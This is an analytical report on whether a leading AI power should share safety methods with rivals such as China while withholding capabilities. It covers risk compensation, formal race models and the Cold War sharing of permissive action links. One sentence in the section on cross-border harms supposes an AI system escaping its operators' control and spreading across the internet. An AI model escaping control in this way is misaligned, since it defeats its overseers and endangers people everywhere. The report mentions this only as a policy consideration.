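# Sharing AI safety methods with rival powers while withholding capabilities

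## What would it mean to share safety methods but not capabilities?

Under the proposal to share AI safety methods but not capabilities, a state or company that leads in artificial intelligence would give its rivals the techniques it uses to make AI systems behave as intended, test them for dangers, and protect them from theft and misuse. It would withhold the knowledge that makes its systems more able. In the field's usage, a capability is anything an AI system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done, such as translating a contract or writing a computer virus. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China. In this report, the sharer is the party that passes on a method, and the recipient is the rival that receives it.

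The case for sharing safety methods rests largely on self-interest. An accident with a Chinese AI system could hurt Americans, and vice versa, so each country has a reason to want the other's systems to be safe. Supporters usually cite a precedent from the Cold War arms race, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. The main worry is that a safety method for AI may also help the recipient build a stronger system.

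### What counts as a safety method

The label covers several kinds of work that have little in common technically.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and keep to the limits its developers intend. For example, a shop's chatbot is aligned in a small way if it refuses refunds outside the shop's policy, even when customers plead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common alignment method, people rate a model's answers and the developers train the model to produce answers that earn better ratings. The method does not determine which answers the raters should prefer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American policy research organisation, notes that the same technique can train a model towards freedom and equality or towards Chinese Communist Party ideology.

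An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous. A bank runs an evaluation when it asks its new chatbot a few hundred awkward questions before customers use it. More serious evaluations test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network.

Interpretability is the study of how a trained model works internally. The field exists because developers build a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its outputs are good, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Even they cannot simply read off why the system gave a particular answer. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, an interpretability researcher looks inside the model for the details of the application that led to the rejection.

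Those numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the costly training that produced it. When a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone have the weights), the large file they receive consists mostly of weights. Weights are the easiest form of capability to transfer, so a proposal that withholds capabilities cannot include handing over the weights of the sharer's best model.

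Security measures protect a model's weights, and the systems that run them, from theft and misuse. For example, a company might require two employees to approve any copying of the weights.

Countries can also share less technical know-how, such as how to run a government safety institute or set up an accident reporting scheme. RAND considers this safer to discuss with China because it exposes fewer sensitive technical details. The United States might even be the one to learn from China here. At the start of 2025, all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

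### Four ways to pass a method on

"Sharing" is at least as vague a word as "safety". It can mean passing on an idea, a written method or a working tool, or having engineers help directly, and each of these brings the two parties into closer contact than the one before. For example, a test for whether a model could help an intruder break into a network could be shared in any of these ways.

One power can share the idea for a safety test by telling a rival to check whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing before releasing it. A rival with good researchers could build the test from that description alone, and the sharer would reveal almost nothing except that it thinks the danger is worth checking for.

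A written method for testing whether a model is dangerous would describe the tasks, the scoring, the conditions under which the model attempts the tasks, and the mistakes that make a dangerous model look harmless. The recipient saves months of trial and error and also learns something about how the sharer's researchers think.

Sharing a working tool gives the recipient the software itself, including the tasks and the scoring program. The recipient can run the test without understanding all of it, and can also take the software apart. It has to trust that the sharer hid nothing harmful in the code.

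In hands-on help, the sharer's engineers work alongside the recipient's engineers to run the test on the recipient's model. This form of sharing is the most likely to work on the first attempt, but it also reveals the most about each side to the other, including things neither meant to show.

Hands-on help also differs politically from the other three forms, because the recipient has to let the helper in. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) distinguish coordination, where parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, where they do the work jointly. Their example of coordination is the ministerial statement that 27 nations and the European Union signed in Seoul, and their example of collaboration is a testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes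 ran together. They also note that a leader may hand technology over if doing so serves its own interests. An idea, a document or a piece of software can be handed over this way without any agreement or reply from the recipient.

Hands-on help is so effective, and so hard to contain, because it transfers tacit knowledge, the know-how that passes between people who work together and that nobody can fully write down. A recipe may include kneading the dough until it is ready, but an experienced baker knows by touch when that is, and the quickest way to learn it is to stand next to the baker. Similarly, an AI engineer who has watched many training runs may sense early that one is going wrong, yet be unable to state a rule that would let a newcomer do the same.

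Because of tacit knowledge, a document may not be enough to pass on a safety method, and a sharer who sends only a document could wrongly believe it has made its rival safer. Tacit knowledge also gives the sharer some protection, since a published outline of a method leaves out much of the skill. The sharer loses that protection once engineers work side by side, because someone who has learned by experience how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests has learned a good deal about training models in general.

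The history of American firms in China suggests how much knowledge can move with people. Bucknall and colleagues describe how these firms set up ventures there to reach customers and hire talent, and how the ventures significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company, and in 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the whole field. Not all of this can be credited to tacit knowledge, since gifted people would presumably have produced good work somewhere anyway. But the example shows that the benefits of working together are hard to confine to one side, and that the sharer may benefit too.

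### Where the proposal came from

An early statement of the dilemma is *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a 2019 policy brief that Imbrie and Kania wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They feared that the United States, China and Russia might rush unreliable AI systems into military service to get ahead of one another, and that these systems might fail or interact in ways that set off a conflict nobody wanted. Working together on safety could lower that risk, but it could also make machine learning more dependable and so allow a competitor to field AI-enabled military systems "more quickly and effectively". Imbrie and Kania did not claim to know which effect would be larger, and they left open how much various countries care about reliability when they field weapons. This matters because safety help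 makes a military less dangerous if it would have deployed an unreliable system anyway, but may lead a military that was waiting for a reliable system to deploy one.

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, gave the proposal its slogan when he called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the American government. According to *Eye on AI* (2020), CSET's notice of a podcast interview with him, he discussed the commission's recommendations on export controls and AI safety.

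NSCAI cautiously raised this idea in its 2021 final report, in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commission judged that Russia and China would probably field AI-enabled weapons that had been tested less rigorously than comparable American ones. Among other remedies, it recommended research into features that stop unauthorized people from using such a weapon or reprogramming it by changing key settings. "If appropriate", it added, the United States could share these methods with Russia, China and potentially other countries to keep weapons from spreading or slipping out of control.

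The official recommendation therefore covered only one family of safeguards for weapons. It did not address sharing ways to align or test the general-purpose models that companies now sell to the public. In a footnote, the commission cited the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union but said it was unclear whether AI has an equivalent, meaning a technology that would make accidental or unauthorized escalation less likely without also making the weapon perform significantly better. If one were found, the commission wanted to decide on cooperation case by case. NSCAI's web summary of the chapter keeps the research recommendation but omits the sentence about sharing the results with Russia and China.

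The proposal has widened since then. RAND applied the PAL comparison to Chinese AI in general, but warned against technical cooperation that might also advance capabilities. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to use their AI dialogue to share AI research, among other things.

### What is left to withhold

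A good deal of safety research is already open to everyone. Academics and companies publish papers on alignment, evaluations and interpretability, and researchers in Beijing can read them on the same day as researchers in California. Many of the papers are joint work. By Bucknall and colleagues' count, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety and then stayed in first place, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author at all. China also produces safety research of its own. A syndicated column in the Jewish World Review cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by roughly 60 percent from June 2025 to April 2026. (Paper counts measure effort better than they measure quality, so this does not show that Chinese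 laboratories have caught up.)

The open question therefore concerns what researchers do not publish. This includes training details that companies treat as trade secrets, internal tools, and the tacit knowledge of the people who do the work. It also includes tests related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which contain information that governments guard for reasons unrelated to AI.

The value of guarding these things depends on how far ahead the sharer is. RAND judged in January 2025 that the United States quite clearly led China in technical safety, but described some of China's systems as among the most advanced in the world. It did not quantify the lead in capabilities. It also considered the objection that secrecy is futile because China's skilled researchers will eventually find most of the same secrets. It answered that even a few months could be an important advantage, particularly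 if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

The objection is weaker than it looks, and for a further reason. Suppose that a recipient would discover some safety method by itself in $T$ months. Sharing it today gives the sharer $T$ months of a safer rival. It also gives the recipient $T$ months of capability spillover, which is whatever gain in capability the recipient draws from the method. If the monthly benefit to the sharer is $b$ and the monthly cost of the spillover is $c$, the sharer's net gain is roughly

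$$T(b - c).$$

A short lead makes $T$ small, which lowers the stakes of sharing but doesn't change whether sharing is good or bad on balance. "They will find it anyway" is therefore as good a reason not to bother sharing as it is to share.

The two delays may differ. A recipient that works harder on capability than on safety might find the capability insight in $T_c$ months and the safety method only after a longer time $T_s$. The net gain is then $bT_s - cT_c$, and sharing looks better than it would with equal delays because it brings forward a distant safety improvement and a capability gain that was coming soon anyway. In this respect, a rival that neglects safety is the best candidate for help, provided it would use what it received. The formula also gives every month equal weight, but RAND's remark about accelerating progress is a reason to doubt that they matter equally. A three-month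 advantage could matter much more in a year of fast progress than in a slow one.

This arithmetic requires at least rough estimates of $b$ and $c$, which differ from method to method. Bucknall and colleagues add that $c$ has two parts. Joint safety work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, or it may help the rival catch up with the leader, and a government that cares mainly about its lead will mind the second much more. For any particular method, a would-be sharer therefore needs to find out whether the help reduces the danger to itself and whether it can give that help without raising the rival's capability.

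## When does making a rival safer make the sharer safer?

The sharer has a selfish reason to help a rival prevent accidents only if those accidents would also harm the sharer, and many would harm only the rival. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper on technology races between states, mention that flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the American military moved quickly from biplanes to jets. Those accidents harmed the United States, not Germany, so Germany had no selfish reason to help prevent them.

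### How a rival's accident reaches the sharer

The effects of an AI accident could spread much further. Stafford and colleagues describe an AI system that analyses intelligence, wrongly concludes that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. If both countries relied on such systems, each system might react to the other before any human could step in, much as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes. Older technology has already come close to causing an accidental war. During the Cold War, American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times.

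Theft can also spread the danger across borders. Criminal groups have stolen cyberweapons from the American government and used them. Someone who steals a cyberweapon's code already has the weapon and doesn't need to build it, as they would with stolen plans for a missile. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would be just as hard to keep inside one country, since it could reach computers anywhere through the internet.

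Trade and open-weight models spread harm too. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* repeats a warning that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would have worldwide effects similar to the COVID pandemic's. It also cites a risk evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. A pathogen made with such help wouldn't stay in the country that trained the model.

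Safety methods do nothing about some cross-border dangers. Stafford and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can find another country's nuclear weapons. In a crisis, that country might launch its weapons early for fear of losing them. The system would be working as intended, and making it more reliable could increase that fear. The case for sharing therefore rests on preventing accidents, theft and misuse, which the recipient also wants to avoid.

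### What sharing costs

Even if a method caused no capability spillover, sharing it would still have two other costs.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each use safer. A navy that doesn't trust an AI system to steer its ships won't install it. If a better testing method then helps the navy make the system fairly reliable, it may install the system on fifty ships. The improvement makes an accident less likely on each ship that uses the system, but with fifty ships using it, there may be more accidents overall. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes that let Chinese organisations drive faster, and notes that American officials had a similar fear about Pakistan's nuclear readiness when they considered sharing PALs.

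Sharing also exposes the sharer's own systems. If a company gives a rival the filter it uses to catch dangerous requests, the rival can practise against a copy until it finds requests that get through. In *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996), four American officers proposed helping new nuclear states keep their weapons safe, and listed a similar worry, the possible disclosure of American nuclear secrets, among the likely objections.

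Some exposure may help the sharer, though. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume that the rival has none and is racing recklessly. Showing some of the safeguards could correct this. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied a related question with a formal model of states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. As Emery-Xu summarises the result, a race is less risky when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Two states that discover they are almost level in such a race may drastically cut safety to get ahead.

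### A break-even rule

A simple formula can combine these considerations. Let $p$ be the chance that the recipient has a harmful accident in a given year, and $H$ the harm that such an accident would do to the sharer. The safety method cuts the risk of each use by a share $e$. The recipient responds by using its systems more, or for riskier jobs, which raises its use by a share $k$. If the spillover costs the sharer $C$ a year, sharing pays when

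$$H\,[\,p - p(1-e)(1+k)\,] > C.$$

The left side is the accident harm that the sharer avoids each year. Any cost from exposure can go into $C$.

In an example with invented figures, the recipient has a 4 percent chance of an accident each year, and the accident would cause the sharer 100 units of harm. The method makes each use 25 percent safer, and the spillover causes 0.6 units of harm a year.

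| Rise in use, $k$ | Yearly accident chance after sharing | Safety gain to the sharer | Gain after subtracting the spillover cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 20% | 3.6% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 33% | 4.0% | 0 | −0.6 |

Sharing leaves the sharer better off if the recipient's behaviour doesn't change, but not if the recipient's use rises by 20 percent. The threshold is a rise of about 13 percent. At that point the recipient still has fewer accidents than before, but the remaining safety gain no longer outweighs the harm from the spillover. At a rise of $k = e/(1-e)$, which is about 33 percent here, the safety gain disappears.

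Multiplying out the brackets makes the rule easier to read:

$$pH\,[\,e - k(1-e)\,] > C.$$

The term $e$ is the safety gain on the recipient's existing use, and $k(1-e)$ is the accident risk from the additional use. The expression in brackets is multiplied by $pH$, the accident harm the sharer could expect without sharing, so a careful rival is a poor candidate for help. If $p$ were 1 percent instead of 4, the gain would be at most 0.25 units, and sharing would not benefit the sharer on balance even with no risk compensation. If $p$ were 10 percent, sharing would still benefit the sharer after a 20 percent rise in use.

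The more a safety method reduces risk, the more use has to grow to cancel the benefit. An 11 percent rise in use cancels a 10 percent cut in risk per use, but use has to double to cancel a 50 percent cut and grow tenfold to cancel a 90 percent cut.

The formula treats $e$ and $k$ as separate numbers, but a bigger cut in risk will usually bring a bigger rise in use. Whether sharing makes the sharer safer depends on how much people increase their use when the risk falls.

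### How much safety people trade away

Economists have argued for half a century about whether safety equipment in cars makes people safer. In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman assumed that drivers weigh risk against other things they want, so a driver with less to fear from a crash will take more risks. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he said that his research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the equipment, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit. In his 1975 paper, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman concluded more cautiously that the evidence was "broadly consistent"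 with some increase in risk-taking.

His result depends heavily on the estimate of what would have happened without the equipment, and other researchers disputed it. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among vehicle occupants. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign that drivers had responded. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some response, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it.

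In the formula, $k$ is about $e/(1-e)$ under Peltzman's original result, near zero under Garbacz's, and somewhere in between under Crandall and Graham's. The size of the effect is still uncertain. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *New estimates of offsetting behavior and their implications for automobile safety regulation*, warned that their own estimate was imprecise. According to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, most tests have found some offsetting, but they used aggregate figures, which can't show whether the drivers who got safer cars were the ones who drove worse. Ordinary drivers probably offset some, but not all, of the safety they gain.

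Racing drivers are a closer parallel to rival AI developers than ordinary drivers are, because they compete with one another. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that safer cars, on average, left the number of driver casualties unchanged because drivers became more reckless. This evidence covers only one sport over one decade.

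The car dispute also shows why it matters whom a safeguard protects. According to Robertson, Peltzman claimed that lives saved inside the car were offset by deaths outside it, among people such as pedestrians. A seat belt does nothing for the pedestrian, so if belts make drivers bolder, the pedestrian is worse off. Better brakes protect both the driver and the pedestrian. When a rival deploys AI, the sharer is in the pedestrian's position. A method that only helps the recipient recover from its own accidents, such as a way to restore its computers quickly after an AI system damages them, works like a seat belt. For the sharer, $e$ is zero, and any rise in use is a pure loss. The sharer should prefer methods that, like brakes, make accidents less likely.

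### What competition adds

Robert Trager and co-authors including Stafford, Emery-Xu and Dafoe have built formal models of risk compensation between competitors. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains one of them, the safety-performance tradeoff model. Each developer chooses how powerful to make its system. A more powerful system brings a larger reward if nothing goes wrong, but is more likely to cause a disaster. When a safety breakthrough reaches everyone, a system of any given power becomes safer, but developers respond by building more powerful systems to outcompete each other, which can completely erase the safety gain.

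The result changes if the developers are already pushing as hard as they can. Where more performance would be prohibitively expensive, a developer cannot convert extra safety into extra power, so the safety gain survives. Developers who care little about safety are the most likely to be in this position. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety improvements may be most useful when developers are not safety-conscious. A cautious developer has room to become less cautious, and only a very large improvement is guaranteed to help there. (The model ignores one complication, which is that a safety method might itself make higher performance affordable. Some risk compensation would then return.)

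Modeling Cooperation also doubts that a safety improvement would make the world more dangerous. In this model, that happens only if the improvement works equally well at every level of power and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice.

Stafford and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result with a different model. Two states advance by chance through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In every period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. The technology becomes completely safe only at the highest level of knowledge. A disaster does 1 unit of harm to each state. Losing the race does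 the loser between 0 and 1 units of harm, an amount the paper calls enmity, so even bitter enemies would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

With enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version if its risk is below about 17 percent. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can wait. Above about 20 percent, the leader can wait too, and if the two draw level they deploy only the weaker version. A safety method that lowers the risk past one of these thresholds can therefore remove a reason for restraint.

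Under the paper's equations, the same shared safety method can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on the level of enmity between the two states. Suppose the states are level at the middle stage of knowledge, and the method cuts the disaster risk of the most powerful version from 25 to 18 percent, while the weaker version carries a risk of 5 percent. The other settings are those used in the paper's charts. At an enmity level of 0.3, the states would use the weaker version without the method but switch to the most powerful one with it, so the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 9 to about 19 percent. At 0.6, they would use the most powerful version either way, so the chance falls from about 26 to about 19 percent.

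This is a formal version of the question that Imbrie and Kania left open in 2019, whether a military would have deployed the unreliable system anyway. It also implies, oddly, that helping a bitter enemy with safety is more likely to make the sharer safer than helping a mild competitor. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the model gives each state only a few versions to choose from, so behaviour jumps at thresholds where a real government might adjust gradually. The direction of the effect is more reliable. Stafford and colleagues also find it with more than two competitors, with accidents that hurt only the state responsible, and with no completely safe level of knowledge.

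Sharing safety methods might also affect how long the race lasts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while a disaster threatens both. In the model, the firms keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, so a method that lowers the risk could also remove a reason to stop.

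### Which rivals to help, and when

Nuclear strategists faced a similar choice when new states acquired the bomb. In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) note that trying to stop proliferation by denying critical materials to a state determined to build a bomb makes that state more likely to build an unsafe arsenal. The United States could condemn the new nuclear power and hope it gives up its weapons, strike it, or accept its weapons and help make them safe.

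In their models, the right choice depends on three things: whether the United States is a purist or a pragmatist about proliferation; the new power's size, affinity with the United States and tolerance for risk; and how far it has got, from not yet having a weapon to having fully deployed its arsenal. A change in any of these can reverse the advice. Frketic and colleagues recommended help only after a state already had the bomb, partly because they expected critics to say that help would encourage proliferation.

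By that standard, China is already too advanced for American help to be what makes it an AI power. But while a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, AI capability keeps growing, so the United States always has something more to withhold. Someone who takes the pragmatist position on today's systems could therefore still take the purist one on next year's.

The size of the gap between rivals also matters. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is far behind gives up, and one that is level can be careful. The danger comes from a state that is slightly behind, strongly averse to losing, and able to win only by cutting corners. If capability spillover helps that state catch up, the risk of a shared disaster falls. The sharer could then be safer from accidents, but it would also be more likely to lose the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI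 Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support from human behaviour. However, the race was short and stylised, participants risked only their own payoffs, and the findings on race position came from exploratory analysis that was not preregistered.

A sharer might also ask for restraint in return, which would hold down $k$ directly. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The laggard can still resume racing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. Such deals work only for certain gaps between leader and laggard. When both near-term AI advances and final victory are very valuable, for example, the laggard must be close enough behind to force the leader to bargain. However, the leader in this model shares general technical knowledge, which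 the proposal to share only safety methods would withhold.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that a sharer without such a deal may sometimes do better to wait until a safety method substantially reduces the danger. They point out that major militaries have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade them to go ahead while large risks remain. The sharer may therefore want to give a rival safety methods for systems it already uses, but withhold those that would make a new kind of weapon just acceptable enough to deploy.

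### Twenty-five percent safer, two percent more capable

Sheehan suggests, as a rule of thumb, that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He says anyone holding technical discussions should closely watch the balance between safety and capability gains, and that if the details seem too risky, the two sides could discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

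Sheehan's ratio of 25 to 2 isn't enough to apply the break-even rule, because a percent of safety and a percent of capability aren't worth the same amount. Their relative value depends on how much accident harm the sharer expected in the first place. Suppose that each additional percent of Chinese capability harms the United States by $v$ units a year, so that $C = 2v$. With the earlier invented figures, and no change in China's behaviour, sharing the technique benefits the United States on balance if $v$ is below 0.5. If China uses its systems 20 percent more, $v$ has to be below 0.2. If use rises by a third, sharing is a net loss for any positive $v$.

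The 25 percent is also very hard to measure, because serious accidents are rare. To show with ordinary statistical confidence that a method had cut the yearly accident rate from 4 to 3 percent, researchers would need more than 5,000 years of operation with the method and as many without it. They can't watch thousands of similar systems for one year instead, because no one has thousands of comparable frontier models. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A model that fails a quarter fewer of these tests isn't necessarily a quarter less likely to cause a catastrophe, since the catastrophe may come from a situation that nobody thought to test. Testing the model alone also can't measure $k$, which depends on what the model's owners do next.

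Capability is easier to test, but "2 percent more capable" has no single meaning. A developer can measure a two-point gain on a particular exam, and researchers have measured some spillovers this way. The same gain may matter a great deal in one field and not at all in another. If a model can already carry out nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack, a small improvement that lets it complete the tenth matters far more to the sharer than a small improvement in its essays, even though either could raise an average score by 2 percent.

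## What did the United States tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, and why?

Few, if any, safety methods add less capability than a permissive action link (PAL). It doesn't make a nuclear bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate, and in the early 1960s American generals worried that it would make their weapons harder to use. The case therefore appeals to people who want to share AI safety methods, but they often describe it loosely. RAND, for example, writes of "cooperation" with the Soviet Union on PALs. American officials and experts explained the concept to the Soviets and passed on unclassified literature, mostly in 1962 and 1963, but didn't give them any PALs or the plans for one.

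### How the locks work

The soldiers who guard a weapon fitted with a PAL don't need to know the code that unlocks it. A headquarters hundreds of miles away can keep the code and send it only with an order to fire, so a rogue officer or a thief who has the weapon can't use it.

The lock prevents unauthorized use. Other parts have to keep a bomb from exploding if it falls from an aircraft or burns in a crash. A missile warhead, for example, may have sensors that prevent it from arming until they detect the acceleration and free fall of flight.

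The earliest devices were mechanical combination locks, some of which covered the socket for a part the weapon needed to work. American engineers then developed coded switches, which they classify by letter.

| Category | Code length | Possible codes | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 digits | 10,000 | Electromechanical switch for ballistic missiles, with a portable device for entering the code |
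| B | 4 digits | 10,000 | Newer parts, and a wired remote control for bombs carried by aircraft |
| C | 6 digits | 1 million | A limit on wrong attempts, after which the lock shuts the user out |
| D | 6 digits | 1 million | Several types of code, including one for training and one that disables the weapon |
| F | 12 digits | 1 trillion | Disables the weapon, as well as locking it, after repeated wrong attempts |

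The limit on attempts made guessing very unlikely to work. A thief who needed ten seconds for each try could try every code on a Category A lock in about 28 hours. If a Category C lock allowed ten tries (an invented figure), the thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code.

A thief might also try to bypass the lock instead of guessing the code. The nuclear physicist Peter Zimmerman passed on one designer's view that bypassing a PAL should be about as hard as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Designers made it harder by placing parts of the PAL deep inside the weapon and adding systems that wreck the weapon's components when someone breaks in.

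These improvements also made the lock harder to discuss with outsiders. An engineer could explain the idea of a 1962 switch without revealing anything about the bomb it was attached to. To explain in detail how a Category F lock resists tampering, the engineer would have to describe the inside of the weapon. Category F systems can even set the size of the explosion, which is a military capability and not a safeguard. (The political scientist Jeffrey Ding later built a theory of nuclear safety assistance on the difference between simple and complex technologies.)

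### Why the United States built them

American engineers developed PALs because the United States had too little control over the nuclear weapons it had set aside for its allies. By 1960 it had spread nuclear weapons across Europe for use by NATO, its military alliance, and many were meant for allied aircraft and missiles. American law required the United States to keep possession of them, but members of Congress who inspected the bases late that year found that it often did so formally but not in practice.

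At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, Representative Chet Holifield described what he and others had seen. He said that friendly nations held the weapons for all practical purposes and that the Americans had "just a token custody". He worried about espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments or strong Communist infiltration, and about "a Colonel's Revolt". Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, had suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans.

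President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the allies after he read the committee's report. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, then studied how quickly the United States could fit locks to the weapons already there. Wiesner listed four purposes that a lock might serve, in order of technical difficulty:

1. stopping a single psychotic individual
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
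3. stopping American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle
4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against a lone psychotic and would deter troops from acting without orders. It couldn't fully achieve the fourth purpose, because someone who had captured a weapon might bypass the lock. Preventing that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tampered with it, and he recommended research on one.

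Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock with a preset numerical code. Bombs that couldn't easily take this lock would get a mechanical combination lock for the time being. Troops would keep the arming plugs for those bombs and for shorter-range missiles in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile so small that soldiers might carry it close to the front.

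The cheapest of Wiesner's five options cost $2.9 million and covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert. The broadest cost $23.4 million and also covered other weapons, including those of American forces in Europe. Kennedy chose this option in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated 6 June. Wiesner expected the work to take until August 1964.

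The military disliked the idea of putting locks on weapons held by American forces. At the closed hearing in September 1962, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he warned that a device developed in a hurry could leave American troops with weapons they couldn't fire if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. Holifield took this seriously, since his group had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. He also thought that locks on American ships might cause needless delays.

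Wiesner had already answered that the government could give the code to any level of command, including the American officer who guarded the weapon. In an emergency, he said, it could release the code and its forces would be as ready as they were without locks. He also reported general agreement that the locks wouldn't make the weapons less reliable.

His answer also shows that the presence of a lock reveals little about who controls a weapon. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had set the codes for its long-range Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that launch crews had checked for this combination until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the locks on those missiles gave the United States little of the control they were supposed to provide.

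Installation of PALs was slow even with the president's support. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO programme first claim on government resources. In August, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on the long-range missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. Some tactical weapons still had no PALs in 1974, and the Navy finished fitting its weapons only in the mid-1990s. American officials therefore told the Soviets about PALs when their own forces had barely begun to use them.

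### How the idea reached Moscow

The idea of permissive action links appeared in the press before the government tried to tell Moscow about it. A 1961 article in the *Saturday Evening Post*, a weekly that any Soviet diplomat could buy, counts as the first step in the sharing. It was published a year before the Cuban missile crisis, so it can't have been a response to it. Congress, meanwhile, kept its work on the subject quiet. In September 1962, Holifield assured Lemnitzer that his committee had handled the matter "on a completely secret basis".

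The first official step came on 19 December 1962, less than two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Kennedy had sent the symposium a telegram of good wishes, and the director of the government's arms control agency also spoke.

The Michigan Daily (1962), a student newspaper, reported McNaughton's speech the next morning. McNaughton described three kinds of restraint that the United States could adopt by itself, without negotiating. One was meant to prevent war by accident, including the unauthorized firing of a nuclear weapon, another to prevent war by miscalculation, and the third to limit the damage if war came anyway.

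McNaughton said the armed forces had both administrative safeguards ("you may not") and physical safeguards ("you can not") against accidental war. His administrative example was the two-man rule, which requires at least two responsible people to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon. A PAL is a physical safeguard, but the newspaper's account of the speech doesn't mention PALs by name or describe a coded lock, so a Soviet official who read only that account would have learned little beyond the principle.

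Two meetings in 1963 allowed for more explanation of permissive action links. One was a Pugwash conference, part of a series where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear dangers. Pugwash was an early example of Track II dialogue, or unofficial talks between experts from different countries. The other meeting, in Chicago, included Soviet officials.

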